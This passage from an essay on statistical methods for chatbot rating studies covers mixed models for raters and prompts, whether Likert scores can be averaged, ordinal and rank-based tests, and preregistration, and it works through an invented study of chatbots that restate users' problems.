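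Some of the 38 commentaries the journal published on the article disagreed with it. Lakens, Uygun Tunç and Tunç replied that nobody can define the full set of possible tasks for measuring a psychological concept, so researchers cannot generalise by sampling from it. Bear and Phillips argued that differences between stimuli are often systematic, and that treating these differences as random does not explain them.

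Both objections apply in part to chatbot studies. Nobody can list all the ways to restate a problem, but a team with access to real conversations has a population of messages to sample from. If restating helps people who are grieving and annoys people with a broken printer, an average over both is not very useful, so the team should report results for the two kinds of message separately. It would still need several messages of each kind.

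### A model with raters and prompts

A mixed model can account for differences between people and between prompts at the same time. For the study with ten messages, the rating that person i gives to the reply to message j is

yᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁xᵢ + uᵢ + pⱼ + dⱼxᵢ + eᵢⱼ

where xᵢ is 1 if the person is in the restating group and 0 otherwise. The other terms are:

- β₀, the average rating without restating
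- β₁, the average effect of restating, which the team wants to know
- uᵢ, how generous person i is
- pⱼ, how high the ratings for message j are with either chatbot
- dⱼ, how much more or less restating helps with message j than on average
- eᵢⱼ, everything else

The model is "mixed" because it contains fixed effects, β₀ and β₁, and random effects. It treats the people and messages as samples from larger populations and estimates how much each random effect varies. The null hypothesis is that β₁ is zero across those populations. If each person rated both chatbots, the model would need another random effect for how much that person likes restating. This version treats a 7-point rating as an ordinary number, but similar models exist for ordered categories.

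Many analyses include uᵢ and pⱼ but omit dⱼ, which is a mistake when the team wants to generalise to other messages. Both groups see replies to the same ten messages, so pⱼ cancels out of the comparison, but dⱼ remains and produces the false positives in the table above.

Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with words and sentences to compare several tests. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for variation only between people, or only between words and sentences, had at least ten times the intended rate of false positives. Tests that allowed for both were very conservative when the words and sentences differed little.

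A mixed model can't make up for having too few messages. With one message, the team cannot separate dⱼ from β₁, because it observes the effect for only that message. With a few messages, the team can estimate only roughly how much the effect varies between them. Even if it could measure the effect for each message perfectly, the 95 percent interval for the standard deviation would run from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate with five messages, from 0.7 to 1.8 times with ten and from 0.8 to 1.3 times with thirty.

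There is no sharp minimum number of messages, but five are clearly too few to show how far a result generalises. With so little data, the software often estimates the variance of dⱼ as exactly zero. The model then gives nearly the same p-value as one that ignores the differences between messages, even though researchers can truthfully report that their model included them.

A team in this position can average each person's ratings, run an ordinary t-test and state that the result applies only to these ten messages. It can also calculate the difference between the chatbots' ratings for each message and test whether the ten differences average zero. The second test accounts for variation between messages, but its result applies only to the people in the study.

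### The two research-idea studies

Si and colleagues analysed their first study in four ways. These are the p-values for the comparison of the top-ranked AI ideas with the human ideas:

| Unit of analysis | Novelty | Excitement |
|---|---|---|
| 228 reviews | below 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 98 ideas | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 70 reviewers | below 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mixed model | 0.023 | 0.039 |

Unlike the lead on novelty, the AI lead on excitement was significant when each review counted as one observation but not when each idea did. Yet counting by idea only lowers the difference from 0.64 to 0.62 points and raises its standard error from 0.24 to 0.25. The design effect is small because most ideas had only two or three reviews. The p-value was already borderline, and it is just above 0.05 in the more defensible analysis by idea.

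The p-value is smaller when each reviewer counts as one observation, even though there are fewer reviewers than ideas. For each of the 70 people who had reviewed both kinds of idea, the team subtracted the average score for human ideas from the average score for AI ideas, which removed differences in how generously people score. But this analysis ignores variation between ideas, so it cannot show that other AI ideas would also seem more exciting than human ones.

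The first two rows include a correction for the five measures. The paper says that the third does too, but its p-values appear to be uncorrected. One comparison in that analysis found a difference of 0.08 points in feasibility with p = 0.74. If that p-value were Bonferroni-corrected, the differences between reviewers would have had a standard deviation of only about 0.4 points on a 10-point scale, which is hard to believe. With a correction, the p-value of 0.01 for excitement would be between 0.025 and 0.075.

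The p-values from the mixed model are also uncorrected. Multiplying them by five raises the one for novelty from 0.023 to 0.115, so the AI lead on novelty is less secure than the first three rows suggest. For the AI ideas that one of the researchers picked by hand, the same calculation gives 0.015, which is still significant.

However, this model may have been too complex for the data, as it also let the AI lead vary by topic and there were only seven topics. For expected effectiveness, it gives the AI lead a standard error of 0.14 points, compared with 0.24 in the analysis by idea. Random variation between single reviews would alone produce a standard error of about 0.19, so the software probably did not fit the model properly.

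In the second study by Si and colleagues, the choice of unit mattered more, because each of the 43 completed projects had four or five reviews (181 in total). The human ideas scored higher overall than the AI ideas, 4.00 against 3.41, with p = 0.01 when each review counted as one observation and p = 0.175 when each idea did. Both p-values are corrected for the false discovery rate.

The first test was also one-sided, while the second was two-sided. A one-sided test by idea would give a p-value of about 0.09, and a two-sided test by review about 0.02, so the change of unit accounts for most of the gap but not all of it. The two-sided test better matches the preregistered hypothesis, which the paper describes as a significant difference between human and AI ideas. Si and colleagues conclude that the evidence is mixed and that they lacked the statistical power to confirm this hypothesis.

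The larger fall in the scores of AI ideas was significant even with only 43 observations (p = 0.004 for the overall score). The team subtracted each idea's score before execution from its score afterwards, so lasting differences in quality between ideas no longer added to the error. This comparison strengthens the result, although regression to the mean may explain part of the fall.

### How many ratings each text needs

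Several recent papers examine how to divide a limited number of ratings between texts and raters. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2026) finds that even five to ten ratings per text are not enough for many common measures. The study used simulated ratings that resembled real data on offensive or toxic posts. One simulated model answered as the human raters did, and the other was slightly distorted. A good test should detect the difference between them.

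The best way to divide ratings between more texts and more raters per text depended on the measure. One measure was the mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's answers and the average human rating of each text. To detect a difference on it with 1,000 texts, Homan and colleagues needed at least 25 raters per text, or 25,000 ratings. More texts with fewer ratings of each worked better when the measure was the number of texts on which each model came closer to the human average.

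*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) found that, for each of its five datasets, a total of 1,000 ratings or fewer was enough on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten ratings per text. This is compatible with the 25,000 figure because the two papers simulated different kinds of data and different gaps between models, and the lower figure applies only to the most favourable measure.

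The advice to collect many ratings per text suits these simulations, where human ratings are the standard both models should match and three ratings per text are too noisy to reveal small errors. A study like the invented one, however, only compares the average ratings of two chatbots, so for a fixed number of ratings, it is better to spread them over as many messages and people as possible.

Both papers also treat the ratings of different texts as independent, as if nobody had rated more than one text. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They drew new samples from a dataset in which 123 people all judged the safety of the same 350 conversations. One method chose raters separately for each conversation, while the other chose a set of raters once and kept all their answers together,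 as in a real study.

Using the same raters throughout gave higher p-values than using separate raters. With 5,000 ratings and a second model with 30 percent of its answers randomly altered, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.045 with the same raters and 0.019 with separate raters. When only 20 percent of the answers were altered, 25,000 ratings were enough for a significant result with separate raters, but even 50,000 were not enough with the same raters.

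In another dataset, the same people had rated batches of 20 social media comments. Keeping the batches together raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500 on four of the eight measures. These figures depend on the data and on how the researchers altered the answers, so they are not a general rule. Pandita and colleagues could make the comparison only because the datasets recorded who gave each rating. Many public datasets leave this out, so their users cannot calculate a design effect.

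## Whether Likert scores can be averaged

To average its ratings, the invented team has to treat the step from 2 to 3 on a 7-point item as equal to the step from 6 to 7. But a Likert item gives ordinal data, which means the answers have an order but the distances between them are unknown. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019), in *Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology*, point out that "completely disagree" may feel close to "moderately disagree", while "moderately disagree" feels far from "moderately agree".

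Williams (2021), in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses*, uses four imaginary people to show that the numbers chosen to code ordered answers can change the result of a t-test. The two who own pets choose the two highest answers to a question about life satisfaction, and the two without pets choose the two lowest. Coding the answers as 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives p = 0.106. Coding them as 0, 1, 1000 and 1002 keeps the same order but gives a p-value below 0.001. A test that uses only the order gives p = 0.33 with either coding.

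Williams also reports the obvious objection that a researcher who chose the codes 1 to 4 may not care what happens with other codes. Nobody would defend the codes 1000 and 1002, but counting the step from 3 to 4 double is defensible, and a team whose result disappears under that coding should worry.

### Metric and parametric methods

Researchers often confuse two properties of a statistical method. A metric method uses the distances between scores. A parametric method assumes that the data, or the errors around a prediction, follow a particular distribution, such as the normal distribution. All four combinations exist:

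| | Uses distances between scores | Uses only their order |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes a distribution | t-test | Cumulative link model |
| Assumes no particular distribution | Shuffling test for two averages | Rank-sum test |

Switching to a "non-parametric" test therefore does not necessarily solve the problem of unequal steps. As Williams explains, a t-test does not formally assume equal steps. Its assumptions are about how the numbers vary. Whether the steps are equal affects what we can infer about people's feelings from a difference in average scores.

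### A better system with a lower average

Liddell and Kruschke, in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (2018), argue that averaging ordinal scores can produce false positives, missed effects and even differences in the wrong direction. They recommend models in which each answer comes from a feeling on a continuous underlying scale that boundaries divide into the available answers.

Take a 5-point item with boundaries at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. Someone whose feeling is 3.8 answers 4, and everyone above 4.5 answers 5, including someone at 7. Feelings about system A follow a normal distribution with mean 4.2 and standard deviation 1. Feelings about system B have a higher mean, 4.6, but a standard deviation of 3. The boundary at 2.5 is 0.7 standard deviations below B's mean, so 24.2 percent of people rate B as 1 or 2. The other shares follow in the same way:

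| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.3% | 4.1% | 19.7% | 37.6% | 38.2% |
| System B | 15.1% | 9.1% | 11.5% | 13.0% | 51.3% |

To find the average score, start everyone at 5 and subtract a point for each boundary that their feeling does not reach:

A: 5 − (0.003 + 0.045 + 0.242 + 0.618) = 4.09

B: 5 − (0.151 + 0.242 + 0.357 + 0.487) = 3.76

B is higher on the underlying scale, but A has the higher average score. With 200 raters per system, a t-test would find A significantly better in about three quarters of studies. This happens because B's very high values all count as 5, while its low values are still scored 1 or 2 and lower its average.

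If A stays the same and only B's underlying mean changes, all three of Liddell and Kruschke's errors appear:

| Underlying mean of A | Underlying mean of B | Average score of A | Average score of B | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.09 | 3.58 | False positive |
| 4.2 | 4.6 | 4.09 | 3.76 | Reversal |
| 4.2 | 5.4 | 4.09 | 4.09 | Miss |

In the top row, even a study with 30 people per group would find a significant difference about a third of the time, although the underlying means are equal.

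These errors occur only when the spreads differ greatly. If B's standard deviation were 1.5 instead of 3, its average score would be about 4.2 and the order would be right. With equal spreads, the order could not reverse, because a higher underlying mean would lower the share of people below every boundary.

Averaging is much safer in the invented study. Suppose that raters' feelings about its two chatbots have means of 4.2 and 5.0 and a standard deviation of 1.4, and that each rater chooses the nearest of the seven answers. The average scores would then differ by 0.76 points, compared with an underlying difference of 0.8 points.

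### Single items and summed scales

Rensis Likert, who invented the method, added up or averaged the answers to several related items. Many methodologists who object to averaging a single item accept averages for a scale that combines several. Their main argument, as Norman (2010) reports in *Likert scales, levels of measurement and the "laws" of statistics*, is that single items may be ordinal but a sum across many items has equal steps.

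Williams replies that this confuses a normal distribution with equal spacing between answers. A sum of many items is closer to normally distributed than a single item, but adding the answers does not show whether a step at one end of the scale equals a step at the other.

The example above supports Williams. If people rate system B on twelve items that all behave like the one in the table, each item has an expected score of 3.76, and so does the average of the twelve. Adding items reduces random error but does not remove the reversal. A scale does better only if its items have boundaries in different places, so that some items separate people who would all give a 5 on the others.

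### The defence of the t-test

Norman is replying to reviewers who reject t-tests on Likert data. Jamieson (2004) had argued in *Likert scales* that even if the steps on the scale were equal, the answers are often skewed or polarised, for example when most students agree that a course was useful. Norman answers that a t-test needs normally distributed averages, and that averages become approximately normal with as few as five or ten people per group. Boneau (1960) tested samples of 5 and 15 from several distributions, and 17 of 20 tests with a nominal error rate of 5 percent had real rates between 4 and 7 percent. Norman concludes that researchers can use parametric methods on Likert data, even with unequal variances, "with no fear of 'coming to the wrong conclusion'".

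Later simulations mostly found similar results. *Five-Point Likert Items* (de Winter and Dodou, 2010) compared the t-test with the rank-sum test on 98 pairings of 14 response patterns. The two tests usually had similar power, and their false positive rates stayed close to 5 percent. *Investigation Into the Effects of Using Normal Distribution Theory Methodology* (2020) simulated patients' ratings, including some clustered at the bottom of the scale, and recommends t-tests "with few restrictions".

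De Winter and Dodou addressed a different question from Liddell and Kruschke. They measured false positives by drawing both samples from the same distribution. In the false-positive row above, the two systems have the same underlying mean but different distributions, so their average scores do differ. The t-test correctly detects that difference, and the mistake is to read it as a difference in average feeling.

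Norman concedes that, strictly speaking, a test on the numbers does not justify conclusions about the feeling behind them. He still thinks the robustness studies resolve this problem, because unequal steps between ratings only distort the shape of the distribution. His argument holds when the two groups have similar spreads, as they probably do in most rating studies. It fails for systems A and B, which have unequal variances, although Norman counts unequal variances as harmless.

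### Which system to choose

A higher underlying mean does not necessarily make B the better choice. The calculation places 38 percent of B's raters above 5.5, more than a full step beyond the last boundary, but these raters all simply ticked 5. Their distance above the boundary comes from the assumption of a normal distribution, and real ratings would contain no information about it.

A company that runs a chatbot for worried people should probably choose A, because 4.5 percent of people rate A as 1 or 2, compared with 24.2 percent for B, and a bad reply could do harm. A novelist who asks for ten opening lines and keeps the best should prefer B if the spread in ratings comes from differences between replies. If the spread comes from differences between people, the company could offer both systems and let users choose.

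Averaging scores also involves a choice of this kind, because it treats one person's move from 1 to 2 as exactly offsetting another's move from 5 to 4. *Ordinal data, metadata, and models*, a blog post on the statistics of such scales, argues that ranking two sets of ratings requires taking a position on these trade-offs, unless one set is better at every level. Using a statistical test to decide only hides the position taken.

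*Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* (Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) recommends checking for that condition, called stochastic dominance, before comparing averages. System A would dominate B if, for every point on the scale, at least as many people gave A that rating or higher as gave B that rating or higher. A has more ratings of 2 or higher, 3 or higher and 4 or higher, but B has more 5s, so neither dominates. Schnuerch and colleagues think a single summary of such data can mislead, whether it comes from a t-test or a rank test. Their method compares four models, in which the two sets of ratings are identical, differ by a constant shift, differ by dominance or differ in a more complex way. For a small study, reporting how many people gave each answer achieves much of the same purpose.

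### The cumulative link model

A cumulative link model estimates the boundaries, also called cutpoints, from the ratings. If 10 percent of people answer 1, the first cutpoint lies at −1.28, because 10 percent of a standard normal distribution is below that value. If another 15 percent answer 2, the second lies at −0.67, with 25 percent below it. The software estimates all the cutpoints together with the difference between the groups.

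For two groups, the model is

P(Y ≤ k) = Φ(τₖ − βx)

where Y is the rating, τₖ is the cutpoint between answers k and k + 1, and x is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The coefficient β is the difference between the groups in standard deviations of the underlying feeling. The probability of one particular answer is the difference between two neighbouring values:

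P(Y = k) = Φ(τₖ − βx) − Φ(τₖ₋₁ − βx)

Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, fit this model to data from an experiment by Fitton and colleagues, in which 102 people learned to assemble a puzzle in virtual reality. Some practised the task, while others watched an avatar do it. Everyone then rated the usefulness of the training from 1 to 5. For people who watched an avatar minimally similar to them, the coefficient was −0.491, so their underlying opinion was about half a standard deviation lower than that of people who practised.

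The last cutpoint was −0.245. Among people who practised, the predicted share of 5s is 1 − Φ(−0.245), or 60 percent. In the other group, it is 1 − Φ(−0.245 + 0.491), or 40 percent. The coefficient had a standard error of 0.315 (p = 0.119), so the data are compatible with effects ranging from a fall of 1.1 standard deviations to a slight rise.

Even specialists can misread these models. Syiem and Velloso wrongly infer that the model makes 4 the most likely answer in the second group, because the group's mean lies between the cutpoints for 4. The model gives 40 percent for 5 and only 34 percent for 4, because the region for 5 has no upper limit. Of the 26 people in this group, 12 actually answered 4 and nine answered 5, so the model fits the data only roughly.

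The basic model assumes that the groups have equal spreads and that the difference between them shifts every boundary by the same amount. It would not rescue the team from the reversal. Fitted to many ratings of systems A and B, it would put A ahead by about 0.1 standard deviations. To find that B has the higher underlying mean, the team must let the spreads differ:

P(Y ≤ k) = Φ((τₖ − βx) / σ)

Here σ is 1 for system A, and the model estimates it for system B. Standard software can fit this model and add random effects for raters and prompts. Bürkner and Vuorre argue for using such models routinely because researchers often have to fit an ordinal model anyway to find out whether averages are good enough, and they can then report that model.

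### What rank tests assume

The rank-sum test, also called the Mann–Whitney or Wilcoxon test, ranks all ratings from both groups together and compares the groups' average ranks. It does not use the distances between answers or assume a normal distribution. Its null hypothesis is that both groups have the same distribution. The test is sensitive to how often a rating from one group is higher than a rating from the other, although researchers often describe it as a comparison of medians.

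When a random rating of system A is paired with a random rating of system B, A's is higher in 37 percent of pairs, B's is higher in 35 percent, and the rest are ties. The rank-sum test would therefore usually find no significant difference, although the median rating is 4 for A and 5 for B. The t-test favours A, while the ordinal model with unequal spreads favours B. The three methods disagree because they weigh B's extra 5s against its extra 1s and 2s differently.

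Rank comparisons can form a cycle. Suppose everyone rates system X as 3. For system Y, 45 percent of people answer 1 and 55 percent answer 4. For system Z, 55 percent answer 2 and 45 percent answer 5. Y then beats X in 55 percent of pairs, Z beats Y in 70 percent, and X beats Z in 55 percent. A team that relied on rank tests could not say which system was best. Averages can't form a cycle, because each system has a single average.

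When each person rates both systems, many researchers use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. Although this test is non-parametric, it treats the points on the scale as equally spaced. It subtracts one rating from the other before ranking the differences, so a change from 1 to 2 counts the same as a change from 4 to 5. The aligned rank transform (ART), a popular way to analyse experiments with several factors, also treats the points as equally spaced, because it averages the raw scores before ranking.

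### What researchers use

According to the lecture notes *Ordinal Models*, Liddell and Kruschke examined 68 psychology articles that analysed ordinal data, and all of them used metric models. Practice in human-computer interaction is more varied. Syiem and Velloso searched the 2024 papers of the CHI conference for those mentioning questionnaires or Likert data. They took a random 100 of the 558 results and kept 94. Those papers contained 28 statistical models, 257 overall tests of several groups or factors, and 309 pairwise comparisons. The table gives the eight most common methods and, for comparison, cumulative link models:

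| Method | Uses | Uses distances between scores |
|---|---|---|
| t-tests | 84 | Yes |
| Analysis of variance | 71 | Yes |
| Kruskal–Wallis test | 70 | No |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | 61 | Yes |
| ART with analysis of variance | 60 | Yes |
| Friedman test | 56 | No |
| Rank-sum test | 34 | No |
| ART for pairwise comparisons | 33 | Yes |
| Cumulative link models | 10 | No |

Of the 527 tests that Syiem and Velloso could classify, 319 made metric assumptions, including 154 non-parametric tests that researchers may have chosen in order to avoid those assumptions. The signed-rank test was the most common follow-up to the Friedman test, which uses only the order of the ratings. Not all 319 are mistakes, because the review also counted questionnaires that combine several items.

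Syiem and Velloso recommend cumulative link models partly for their statistical power. When they reanalysed the nine workload ratings in the puzzle experiment, they found two significant differences where the original analyses of variance had found none, with p-values of 0.019 and 0.037. But each of the nine models compared three groups with the people who practised, which makes 27 comparisons. If there were no real effects, an average of 1.35 comparisons would still be significant at the 0.05 level, so two are poor evidence that the new method is more sensitive.

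The earlier simulations by Howcroft and Rieser are better evidence. Howcroft and Rieser fitted ordinal models to real ratings of computer-generated text and used the estimates to simulate comparisons of two systems, with 50 to 500 texts and 3 or 10 ratings of each. Each simulated rater rated 25 texts. The ordinal mixed model detected the difference more often than the linear one in every setting, and with 50 texts it was about as powerful as the linear model with 100 texts.

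The size of that advantage is uncertain. The simulated ratings came from an ordinal model, which favours ordinal analysis, and all the simulated differences were real, so the comparison does not show whether the ordinal model also gives more false positives. Olsson (2022), in *Power Properties of Ordinal Regression Models for Likert Type Data*, also generated ratings from an ordinal model. Ordinal regression had the most power, followed by the t-test and then the rank-sum test, but the differences were small with 30 people per group. Changing the analysis is therefore unlikely to make the invented team's sample twice as informative.

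### Ceiling effects

A ceiling effect occurs when so many people choose the top answer that the item can no longer show improvement. In the puzzle experiment, 53 of the 102 people rated the training's usefulness as 5, and another 31 rated it as 4.

With the boundaries used for systems A and B and a standard deviation of 1, raising the underlying mean from 3 to 4 raises the average score by 0.93 points, while raising it from 5 to 6 adds only 0.31. If a new chatbot is one underlying point better on both hard and easy questions, its average score may therefore rise three times as much on the hard ones. A team testing the interaction could conclude that the new chatbot is better mainly on hard questions.

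An ordinal model can correct for a ceiling effect only by assuming a shape for the part of the distribution above the last boundary. If everyone gives one system a 5, the model can't estimate the difference between that system and the other, because any sufficiently large shift fits equally well. Harder prompts or a more demanding top label, such as "could not be better", would provide the missing information. Floor effects work the same way.

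### Raters who use the scale differently

Some people never give a 1 or a 5, while others give mostly 1s and 5s. When each person rates both systems, those who use more of the scale have more influence on the averages. Suppose three people prefer system B by one point each and a fourth prefers system A by four points. A gets the higher average, although three of the four people prefer B. The fourth person may feel more strongly or may just use more of the scale, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone.

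Some researchers standardise each person's ratings to the same mean and spread. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) warn in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* that this doesn't necessarily make people comparable, because their ratings may not follow a normal distribution. A random effect for raters in an ordinal model accounts for how generously each person rates, but not for how widely they spread their ratings. The invented team can use neither method because each person rates only one reply. Random assignment at least prevents these habits from systematically favouring one chatbot.

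Defining each answer clearly also helps. Howcroft and Rieser's data included two sets of ratings of the same texts, and raters given more detailed instructions agreed more with each other.

### When to ask for a preference instead

A team that only needs to choose between two systems can show people both replies and ask which they prefer. The answer does not depend on how each person uses a 7-point scale, and people can still choose between two replies when they would have rated each a 7. Asking for pairwise preferences is therefore often better than asking for ratings when two good systems differ slightly.

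Preferences also discard information, because they do not show whether both replies were good or both were terrible, or how much better one was. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that a system can win most comparisons and still be the worse choice because it sometimes fails catastrophically. If people's feelings about systems A and B vary independently and they always choose the reply they feel better about, B wins 55 percent of comparisons. A team that counted only wins would not learn that a quarter of people rated B as 1 or 2.

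Ethayarajh and Jurafsky therefore suggest asking people to read several outputs from both systems and estimate how likely they are to prefer one system to the other. They tested this on stories by humans and by four sizes of GPT-3, a language model that is long out of date. With the new question, they found all five results they expected, such as a preference for each larger model over the next smaller one. With average ratings on a 5-point scale, they found two. The ratings also put the largest model significantly above the human writers, which they think is probably an error. But the expected results were assumptions drawn from earlier research, and raters in more recent studies have scored AI replies above human ones for empathy, so people may really have preferred the model's stories.

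## How to plan and report a small rating study

A correction for twelve tests covers the twelve ratings on the questionnaire, but not analyses that the team tried and left out of the paper.

Suppose the restating reply had led by only 0.6 points on "felt understood", with p = 0.10. The team then notices that two of the 30 people in the restating group finished unusually fast, and that both answered 2. Without them, the lead grows to 0.8 points and p falls to 0.02. Excluding careless readers is reasonable, but if the two had answered 7, the team might never have checked how fast they finished.

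### How much undisclosed choices matter

The table shows how often such choices would give a false positive in the invented study if restating had no effect.

| What the team does | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| Runs one test, fixed in advance | 5% |
| Tests with and without the fastest tenth of raters, and reports the better result | 6% |
| Reports "felt understood" or satisfaction, whichever is significant (correlation 0.5) | 9% |
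| Tests after 10, 20 and 30 people per group, and stops as soon as p is below 0.05 | 11% |
| Does the same after every 10 people, up to 100 per group | 19% |
| Writes five restating prompts, runs a separate study of each, and reports one that works | 23% |
| Reports whichever of the twelve ratings is significant (correlation 0.5) | 32% |

The last row also covers a team that invents its hypothesis after seeing the results. If warmth has the smallest p-value, the team can write that it expected restating to make the chatbot seem warmer, and readers will think that was the only test it planned.

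Together, these choices can produce many false positives. In 2011, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn simulated researchers who could choose between two outcome measures, add ten people per group after a first look at the results, adjust for gender and drop one of three conditions. When all four options were available, 61 percent of the simulated studies with no real effect gave a significant result.

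Researchers with no stake in the outcome also make different choices when they analyse the same data. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites a large project in which independent researchers reanalysed data from published studies in the social and behavioural sciences. They reached the original conclusion in 74 percent of the reanalyses but closely matched the original estimate in only 34 percent.

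AI studies add choices about prompts and models. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Combining nine models, three system prompts, five questions and a few other choices gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. On an index where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below 0 to above 1. Some of that range must reflect real differences between models and questions, but a researcher who reported only one version could have claimed strong anchoring, no anchoring or the opposite effect.

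### What preregistration fixes

A preregistered plan is public and time-stamped, so readers can check whether the reported test was the planned one. They need to know this before they can trust a stated 5 percent error rate.

Vaccaro cites two kinds of evidence for preregistration. In a 2015 project that repeated psychology studies, 97 percent of the originals had significant results but only 36 percent of the replications did. Preregistered studies also report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. We would expect this if preregistration limits undisclosed choices, but researchers who preregister may also differ in other ways.

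Preregistration does not improve a bad design. If the invented team had registered its original comparison, the restating reply would still have been longer. Registering a vague plan, such as "we will compare the ratings", would leave nearly every choice in the table open.

Preregistration makes more sense for a rating study than for an AI experiment that any sceptic can rerun in 30 seconds, because raters take time and have to be paid, even though the replies are almost free. Horton, Filippas and Manning argue that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of preregistering it. They have a point about experiments that are so easy to rerun, but Vaccaro replies that low costs make it easier to search for a version that works.

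Another objection is that researchers can explore privately and then register whatever worked. Vaccaro would make them disclose their pilot tests, although a dishonest team could still lie. This problem is less serious for rating studies, because a team that picks its best prompt in a pilot and then tests it once on new raters and new messages still has a 5 percent false positive rate. The result applies only to that prompt, not to restating in general. The false positive rate rises only if the team runs several such tests and hides the failures.

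Critics also worry that a fixed plan discourages unexpected discoveries, and that any single registered version of an experiment is arbitrary. Researchers can still run analyses outside the plan, but they have to label them as exploratory. They can also register a set of prompts and models, with a rule for combining the results.

Vaccaro proposes that researchers record the following before an AI experiment:

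- the exact model version, its settings and the date of access
- the full text of every prompt
- how many prompts and models they tried in pilots, and whether the results shaped the hypothesis
- the primary outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it
- what they will do with refused or garbled responses
- every prompt and model in any robustness check, all of which they must report
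- the version and prompt of any language model that scores the responses

The proposal is for experiments in which AI agents are the participants. A rating study also needs to specify the wording of the items, the number of raters, the rule for excluding raters and when recruitment stops.

### The redesigned study

The invented team starts again with the narrower claim that an accurate restatement makes people feel more understood than an equally long passage that restates nothing. This comparison controls for length. The team keeps the advice-only reply as a third type of reply and leaves the inaccurate restatement for a later study.

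"Felt understood" is the primary outcome, and the primary comparison is between the restating replies and the equally long ones. Satisfaction and willingness to follow the advice are secondary outcomes. The team drops the other nine items because each person will now rate twelve replies, and rating each reply on all twelve items would require 144 answers per person.

The smallest difference that matters is still half a point. The team writes this down before seeing the results, because it would be tempted to lower the threshold after seeing a difference of 0.3 points.

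The team again recruits sixty people, but each person reads twelve different messages, four with each type of reply, in random order. The messages come from a random sample of 40 that real users have agreed to share. Each message has three replies, so there are 120 replies, and each gets six ratings. People who see all three types may notice what the team changed. Showing each type to a separate group would avoid this problem but would need about 90 people per group, or 270 in all, for the same precision.

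To choose these numbers, the team uses simulation, as Card and colleagues did for language research, and sets the true difference to half a point. It should also simulate a true difference of zero to check that the analysis gives false positives only 5 percent of the time.

The simulation needs assumptions, which should come from a pilot or from similar data. Here, single ratings have a standard deviation of 1.4, and stable differences between people account for 30 percent of the variance. The effect of restating varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 points from message to message, and by the same amount from person to person. For a balanced design like this one, a formula for the standard error gives roughly the power that a simulation would:

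| Messages | Power with sixty people, alpha 0.05 | The same, alpha 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 71% | 35% |
| 20 | 83% | 53% |
| 40 | 92% | 69% |
| 80 | 95% | 77% |

With 12 messages, increasing the number of people from 60 to 120 would raise the power at the 0.05 level to only about 80 percent. Adding eight messages instead would raise it slightly more and cost much less.

The team should put equal effort into the prompts for all three types of reply. If it revises the restating prompt twenty times but uses first drafts of the others, a difference in ratings could reflect the quality of the prompts rather than the type of reply. The team develops all the prompts on messages that are not in the study, then settles on one model version and generates each reply once. If the model refuses to answer a message, the team replaces that message for all three types.

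Before seeing the first reply, each person answers a simple question about the instructions. The team excludes anyone who gets it wrong, so the exclusions cannot depend on what people thought of the replies. Recruitment stops when sixty people have finished, and nobody analyses the ratings before then.

The team uses a mixed model with random effects that let both the average rating and the effect of restating vary between people and between messages. It treats the ratings as numbers so that the result is in points, and registers an ordinal model as a check. It also decides in advance that, if the software cannot fit the full model, it will calculate the difference for each person and for each message, test both sets of differences, and claim an effect only if both tests are significant.

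The team applies a Holm correction to the two secondary outcomes and treats everything else as exploratory. If restating seems to work best for messages about relationships, the team can report this as an idea for another study. Testing it requires new raters and new messages, because the idea came from the old ones.

### One result, two paragraphs

Suppose the study finds a difference of 0.38 points on the primary outcome. It would justify a paragraph like this:

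> Sixty paid volunteers rated chatbot replies to 40 messages. On a 7-point item about feeling understood, replies that restated the problem scored 0.38 points higher than equally long replies that did not (95 percent interval 0.09 to 0.67, p = 0.012). This was the preregistered primary comparison. The true difference may be smaller than half a point, which the plan defined as the smallest that matters. The data do not establish an effect on satisfaction (0.32 points, p = 0.07 after Holm correction) or on willingness to follow the advice (0.12 points, interval −0.17 to 0.41). Length alone is an unlikely explanation, because the equally long replies without a restatement scored about the same as the shorter advice-only replies (difference −0.06, interval −0.35 to 0.23). Restating may still have helped by reminding readers of the problem. The raters only imagined having written the messages,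 and they saw all three types of reply.

The same data could also produce this paragraph:

> Chatbots that restate a user's problem are significantly more empathic (p = 0.012) and leave users more satisfied (p = 0.033). Feeling understood is therefore the key to user satisfaction. Restating had no effect on whether users followed the advice.

Every number in the second version is correct, but the team measured feeling understood, not empathy, and the p-value for satisfaction is uncorrected. The second sentence presents the hypothesised mechanism as a finding, although the study did not test whether feeling understood raises satisfaction. The last sentence treats a non-significant result as proof of no effect and describes a rating as if it were behaviour. The second version also doesn't give the size of any difference.

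*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for claims that makes overstatement harder. A claim should name the population and task, the change in the AI condition, the estimated effect with its interval, the comparison, the study period, and the limits beyond which the claim needs more evidence. A claim that does not fit the template probably goes beyond what the study supports.

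### What a threshold of 0.005 demands

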